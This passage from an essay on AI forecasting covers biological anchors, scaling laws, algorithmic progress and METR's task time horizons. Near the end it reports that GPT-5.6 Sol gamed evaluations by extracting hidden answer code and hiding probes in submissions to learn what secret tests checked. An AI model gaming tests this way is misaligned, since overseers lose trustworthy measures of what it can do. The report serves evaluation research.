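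Together, the trends determine the growth of effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. In Alexander's comparison, the expected growth was a factor of 3.6 a year, based on the combined assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023 to include feedback from AI to research. The actual growth was a factor of 10.7 a year. When Crox put the new estimates into Davidson's model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

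Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was sound and one number ruined the result. He is right that the corrected model gives a date close to many current forecasts. But agreement with other forecasts doesn't test the thresholds, because those forecasts often come from people who know the same data, and the model and the forecasts could be wrong in the same way.

Some critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and that its estimate of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers.

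In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she had used single values for the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress, which made the model overconfident. Probability distributions would have shown how much of the uncertainty came from algorithms and made early dates more likely. His own version gave a median of 2036.

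### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that we cannot infer how much of a resource a differently built machine needs from how much the brain uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted the date of human-level AI by working out when computers would have 20 watts of power. He considered counting operations no better, because developers will probably reach human-level AI by using computing in a way the forecaster has not imagined.

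The analogy shows that a quantity can be measured in the same unit for brains and computers and still not be useful for forecasting. It is less persuasive against training compute, because neural networks improve fairly regularly as developers train them with more computing, whereas supplying more electricity to the same program does not make it smarter.

Yudkowsky also pointed to a pattern called Platt's law, by which forecasters always place human-level AI about 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 median fits it exactly. According to *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky expected that two years before human-level AI arrived, somebody would publish another biological estimate placing it 30 years away. By 2022, however, Cotra's median was only 18 years away.

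Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions the report does not make about how developers would build transformative AI. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to limit the plausible dates. If developers will be able to afford a very wasteful way of training transformative AI by some date, a more efficient way can only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky's unknown route would then be a reason to expect AI sooner than the model implies.

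Karnofsky's defence works best for the evolution anchor, which assumes the least about how clever developers are. It works less well for the median, which depends on how Cotra weighted the anchors. Cotra also used the model as more than a bound. In 2022 she recalled that its probabilities had been roughly close to her overall view at the time. The date when a training run becomes affordable is not a strict upper limit, because a developer still has to collect the data, solve the technical problems and decide to spend the money.

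Alexander was more sympathetic to the biological comparison itself. In 2022 he gave particular weight to Christiano's finding that human technologies are often within a few orders of magnitude of their natural counterparts. If that holds for minds, the amount of computation the brain does is at least weak evidence of how much a machine would need. But this evidence is too weak to choose between the short-horizon and medium-horizon thresholds, which differ by a factor of roughly 1,000.

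Cotra had anticipated much of Yudkowsky's objection. She did not assume that a machine must use as much computing as a brain. Her medians span 13 orders of magnitude, she allowed for thresholds above all of them, and she took the amount of training in the neural-network anchors from machine learning. Yudkowsky replied that the range between the computation in a childhood and that in the whole of evolution is too wide to give a useful date. The range does narrow the date somewhat, because a doubling takes only about a year on average under her assumptions, but the median still depends on how much weight she gave each anchor. The median would be about 2034 with all the weight on the short horizon and about 2058 with all of it on the long horizon.

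Spreading probability over anchors also did not protect the forecast from faster progress in algorithms. Each threshold is the computing needed with 2020 algorithms, and Cotra assumed it would fall at a fixed, slow rate. She considered breakthroughs that would suddenly make an impossible training run feasible, but the calculation for each anchor includes only steady progress. Algorithms improved much faster than that, so all six dates were too late.

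Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that by 2026 no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced deep learning. He counts the reasoning models of 2024, which use more computation while they work on a question, as a modest change within the same approach. He still credits Yudkowsky for arguing that AI would arrive before the 2050s whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly, because if it did not, researchers would have decades to find something better.

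It is hard to say what would count as a new approach, because any method that does the same job with less computing can qualify as algorithmic progress in Cotra's model, even if it works in a completely different way. A forecaster can add such a method to the model after its discovery, but cannot use the model to predict when somebody will discover one.

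## Scaling laws and effective compute

Cotra had to estimate how much training compute a transformative system would need without having one to measure. Researchers can get closer to measuring this with language models. They train many small models, record how well each one predicts text, and fit a curve, called a scaling law, that relates performance to the resources used. Scaling laws are the most serious attempt so far to measure the bridging assumption, because they link computing to performance with data instead of judgement.

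### Loss, model size and data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law when developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text or the training compute, which means that every tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

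Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss that comes from using a network of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

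1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. The ideal predictor would give it about 18%.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and about five times as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Developers had been making their models too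 large for the compute they used, so forecasts that extended the trend in parameter counts before 2022 were partly based on this mistake.

### Corrections since 2022

Both papers are now dated, although researchers still use the 2022 formula as a baseline. Kaplan and colleagues relied mostly on very small models and did not adjust the training schedule to the amount of text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they extrapolated from the early stages of training, which biased their advice towards large models and short training.

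The 2022 formula had errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their data points instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. Their original constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although they trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio their two other methods supported. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

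The new constants raise Chinchilla's calculated loss only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97, but they raise the floor *E* more, from 1.69 to 1.82. The part of the loss that more compute could remove therefore shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. With 100 times as much compute, divided equally between model size and training text, the loss would fall only to 1.89.

The exponents also affect the recommended number of training tokens per parameter for much larger models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio is proportional to *C*^((α − β)/(α + β)), where *C* is compute. If compute grows a millionfold, the ratio more than triples with the original exponents but falls by about 30% with the corrected ones.

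Even the corrected formula only minimises loss for a given training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

The 2022 formula fits its whole original dataset well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones increases. The formula adds separate terms for model size and data, whereas *Skaling* (2026) uses a formula in which size and data interact. The paper fits both formulas to training runs that used little compute, then compares their predictions for 112 runs that used much more. The average error was 0.6% for the new formula and about 2.3% for the old one. The old formula's error was largest, at 3.5%, near the recommended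 ratio of text to model size. On a loss of 1.97, an error of 3.5% is 0.07, which is more than 40% of the maximum reduction in Chinchilla's loss that further computing could achieve.

### From loss to abilities

Forecasters of machine intelligence want to know what a model will be able to do, but they cannot work that out from a loss of 1.89. With its original constants, the formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss will be 0.06 lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Nobody could have calculated that gain from the formula. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including econometrics and formal logic. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

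Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse, or followed no clear trend. Some results also depended on who ran the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one team's models but followed a clean curve in another's.

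Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skip the loss and predict accuracy *Q*, corrected for guessing, directly from training compute:

−ln(*Q*) = *A*/*C*^α

*A* and α differ between tests. The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Over twelve tests, the average error was 2 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. Errors on individual tests ranged from 0.6% for a set of science questions to 13% for a programming test. Predicting loss first and then accuracy worked less well because the errors of the two steps accumulate.

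These results are more compatible than they seem. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the whole training process and chose popular tests, while Lourie and colleagues took a wider set of tasks from existing data. When they fitted the curve, Krajewski and colleagues also left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, so their method needs models that have already begun to succeed at a task. It cannot predict when models will first do something that none can do yet, which matters most for forecasting machine intelligence.

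The distances are also short in calendar time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a factor of 6.7 takes 16 months. On one test in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts were useful if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, a gap of a little over three years. OpenAI extrapolated further with GPT-4, predicting its average result on a programming test from models with a thousandth of its compute, although results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

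Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how well the best models do at a given level of compute after developers have finished adapting them for use, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. They collected results for about 7,000 models and, for each of six tests, fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give scores of 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard mathematics problems and 42% for difficult science questions.

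They then checked whether curves fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. On four of the six tests, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, later models kept scoring above the curve. Overall, the results are good evidence that compute sets a fairly stable limit on some abilities, but only over a short time. Each period after the first lasted three months, and the check covered only levels of compute already in the earlier data.

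Loss is a much better guide to ability when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same text to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design. But developers constantly improve their training text, so it rarely stays the same for long outside an experiment.

### Effective compute and Aschenbrenner's forecast

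Forecasters calculate effective compute by multiplying actual training compute by the factor by which algorithms have become more efficient since a base year. If 2026 methods need one-ninth as much compute as 2024 methods for the same result, a 2026 training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, with 2024 as the base year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, so effective compute was growing tenfold a year. He compared the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with that from a preschool child to a bright high-school student. He thought it plausible that a second step of that size by 2027 could produce a model able to do the work of an AI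 researcher. He treated the gains from letting models use tools or think for longer separately, and found them harder to measure.

Aschenbrenner's growth rates have held up well, since the actual growth in Crox's comparison was a factor of 10.7 a year. tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The two models came out about two years apart, which matches the pace Aschenbrenner expected for compute.

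GPT-4.5 also shows why this does not settle the forecast. tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and which probably differed little in efficiency. With a tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4.5 performed at least as well on tests as that trend implied. But programming was the most commercially important skill, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at it than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

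Nobody can fully score Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 before the end of that year. Its weakest part is the comparison with schoolchildren. He measured the two inputs but judged the outcome by analogy, because he had no measurement of how much effective compute separates a bright student from a researcher.

### Whether computing and algorithms are separate factors

Multiplying the two growth rates makes sense only if an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

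They first changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of 2. The individual savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design they used for comparison. Even with generous estimates from other research for better training text and other changes they had not tested, the total saving was less than a factor of 100.

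In a comparison of the two designs at different sizes, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. In a transformer, the design that most language models now use, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

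The reason is a difference in exponents. Suppose that the removable part of the loss falls as 1/*C*^*p* for the old design and as 1/*C*^*q* for the new one, where *q* is larger than *p*. To match the new design at compute *C*, the old one needs an amount proportional to *C*^(*q*/*p*), so

advantage of the new design ∝ *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

If *q* exceeds *p* by 0.25, every tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage 1.8 times larger, even if nobody invents anything. An observer who sees only that efficiency rises every year would mistake this for a steady flow of new ideas.

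Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

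The researchers' largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, over 100,000 times less than the level they extrapolated to. They also warn that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The exact factors deserve little trust, but the main result is more robust, since the first two rows still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in exponents by 25%.

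Epoch AI published *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, in which a team at the University of Chicago reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of computing to develop and test.

The difference matters most to a forecaster if compute growth slows. While compute grows steadily, multiplying two fixed rates gives about the right answer, whatever the true cause. But in Cotra's calculation, algorithms keep improving at the same rate after spending reaches its limit, whereas if Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress would slow too.

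The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their parameters at a time becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. The same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

### Estimates from 2 to 60 times a year

Other methods give much higher estimates of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many tests into one scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 6 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives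 a higher estimate. It draws a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with the least training compute, and gets a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly factor | Years for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, adding up known changes | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 6.3 |
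| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on many tests | About 6 | 3.9 |
| MIRI, low | Test scores of the most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.5 |
| MIRI, high | As above | 60 | 1.7 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure includes everything developers do after pretraining, which the estimates based on loss leave out. It also measures catch-up, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reproduce an ability that somebody else has already shown. Progress at the frontier could be much slower, because discovering a method is harder than copying it. As with capability density, training on test questions may inflate the figure. Many later models also use more computing when they answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it was.

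Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by almost a factor of 10. It also raises the possibility that most of the progress comes from better training text, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for it. Gundlach and colleagues could not have detected this because they ran no experiments on datasets.

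These explanations make the lower figures more credible for forecasting new abilities and the higher ones more credible for forecasting when existing abilities become cheap, but they do not narrow the range much. Raising the annual factor from 3 to 16 shortens the wait for a 1,000-fold gain by almost four years. At current growth rates, a tenfold error in any threshold would change the wait by far less.

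### Training compute becomes hard to read

Training compute used to be the more reliable half of the calculation. Each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and Transformer calculates that to continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. It therefore probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4, and on Aschenbrenner's trend it should have used about 16 times as much.

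A chart of training compute for OpenAI's main models would show growth suddenly halting, yet the company did not cut back on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025. The usual figure for training compute covers only the final training run, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final runs or serving customers. Total spending may therefore be a better measure of a company's effort, but nobody has fitted a scaling law to it.

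Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up the later stages of training. That prediction is hard to check because there are no reliable public estimates of the training compute of GPT-6 or the other closed models of 2026. Forecasters who want to extend the series of training compute figures now have to guess the latest values.

### Computing for reasoning

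GPT-5 needed less compute because OpenAI had focused on post-training, which comes after pretraining. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers, so it uses more compute to answer each question.

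The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted covers only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though at a much higher cost per answer. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that equals a year's growth in effective compute. He had expected a change like this but left it out of his calculation.

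The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this account. Immediately after pretraining, models scored close to the best for their compute on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and following instructions. What developers do after pretraining therefore matters much more for those two skills.

A developer can now reach the same score in several ways. Krajewski and colleagues measured how often a model solves a programming problem at least once in *k* attempts. The success rate rose predictably with *k*, and faster for models with more training. A small model with many attempts can therefore match a larger model with few, so the ability does not appear at a single amount of training compute.

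The computing a model uses to answer also makes test scores harder to interpret. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores may level off as this computing increases either because the model has reached its limit or because the testers set a tight budget or a short time limit. A forecast that extends test scores against training compute therefore has to state how much computing the model could use for each answer.

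### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, he wrote, but progress then stalls, and general methods that use more computing eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His argument supports Moravec against critics such as Duch, who thought that the right structure mattered as much as speed.

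Kaplan and colleagues provide some support for Sutton. Within a wide range, a transformer's width and depth hardly affected its loss, while its size, the amount of training text and the compute used mattered a great deal. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested also made little difference.

But the transformer is itself a change of structure, and it accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If their extrapolation is right, a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much computing to match a transformer.

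Sutton could fairly answer that the transformer contains almost no human knowledge about language and won because it makes better use of computing, which narrows the disagreement. His essay is a good argument against writing a theory of grammar into a program, but it doesn't show that a network's architecture is unimportant, since the architecture determines how much the network gains from each additional FLOP.

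The transformer gives little support to Jagers op Akkerhuis either, because its inventors did not derive it from a theory of how complex systems evolve. A forecaster would have struggled to recognise its importance early, since its advantage was modest at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may again depend on finding fundamentally new designs. Some of these might do worse than existing designs in small experiments, so researchers could overlook them until somebody pays for a large experiment.

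## Extending the length of tasks that AI systems complete

Scaling laws leave it uncertain what work a model will be able to do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures this directly by tracking the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Forecasters extend the trend to a threshold, such as a month's work. They do not need to estimate the brain's speed or training compute.

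### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

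The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years' experience. It used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts at each task as the task's length, and researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

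*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. For a system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and about a tenth of it when β is 0.6.

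METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long it can work alone, and that AI systems usually finish those tasks several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in an hour.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to almost two hours for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate.

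### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The first five values in the table come from that release.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
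| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting program that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table gives the corrected value for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.5, so the increase between them was probably a little larger than the table shows.

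When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. In November it published a further update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

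### How the choice of data determines the date

These forecasts often use a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees often start to be productive after about a month. To reach it from 12 hours, the horizon has to double log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 times. METR's January release gives three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the data go. The table counts from the release of Opus 4.6, and its last column starts from that model's 80% horizon, about 70 minutes by METR's March figures.

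| Data since | Doubling time (days) | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 747 days (February 2028) | 1,407 days (December 2029) |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 497 days (June 2027) | 937 days (August 2028) |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 337 days (January 2027) | 634 days (November 2027) |

The choice of window moves the 50% date by more than a year, and the choice of success rate moves the date by ten months to almost two years. An error in the starting point matters less. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of only 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks that METR keeps private, and starting from that figure would delay the 50% dates by two to five months.

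Forecasts based on recent data have been more accurate so far. A forecaster who started from o3's two hours in April 2025 and used the long-run doubling time of 207 days would have expected 5.4 hours by February 2026. With the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues calculated from 2024 models, the forecaster would have expected 8.4 hours, which is closer to the 12 hours METR measured. In January 2026 a METR employee published forecasts of the year's progress in software engineering, and a month later described them on the blog Planned Obsolescence as already much too conservative.

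But growth rates estimated over short periods rest on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven for 2024 and early 2025. The estimated rate also depends on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimated time horizons of older models such as GPT-4 went down and those of newer models such as GPT-5 went up. The estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

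There is also reason to expect slower growth. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computing, because developers can raise that share quickly only while it is small.

A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

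Models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it could have inflated growth in 2024. It can't explain the growth after that, which was all above the easy stretch. Task length rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling 3.6 times in less than a year, or once every 97 days.

### How few tasks support the longest horizons

Forecasts start from the longest time horizons measured so far, where METR has the least data. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The highest of any set of noisy estimates tend to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons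 by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Another problem is that occasional failures on very easy tasks raise a model's 50% horizon, because a logistic curve can fit them only by becoming shallower. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Critics have concentrated on the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explained that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give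 acceptable error bars, and conceded that time horizons, though easy to interpret, use data inefficiently.

METR has since tested whether the public tasks matter by leaving them out. For most models, this changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell much more, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the drop to how much a handful of tasks can change a result. This explanation clears Anthropic of training on the tasks, but it supports the critics' main complaint.

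The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR's tasks are too easy or their estimated lengths too high, every model's horizon rises by a similar factor and the slope of the trend stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how human times were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, a possible bias that remains untested, the long tasks look shorter than they should and true growth is faster than the measured trend.

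In a post on the method's limitations, one of METR's main authors also complains that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support (METR, 2026).

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

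| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours requires 4.6 doublings, which take 13 months at the fastest of METR's three rates and almost two and a half years at the slowest. On the most generous scoring, Sol had already passed the threshold of a working month. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other tests and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

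The middle figure is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. Counting cheating as failure could understate a model's ability, since a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly.

### From test tasks to real work

Time horizons matter mainly if a system that can do month-long test tasks can also do month-long jobs. Forecasts based on them have to assume this, although most jobs are less tidy than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. But even the messier tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring.

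In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's curve and the forecasts based on it greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He relies mainly on OpenAI's internal figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be about three hours or less, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks.

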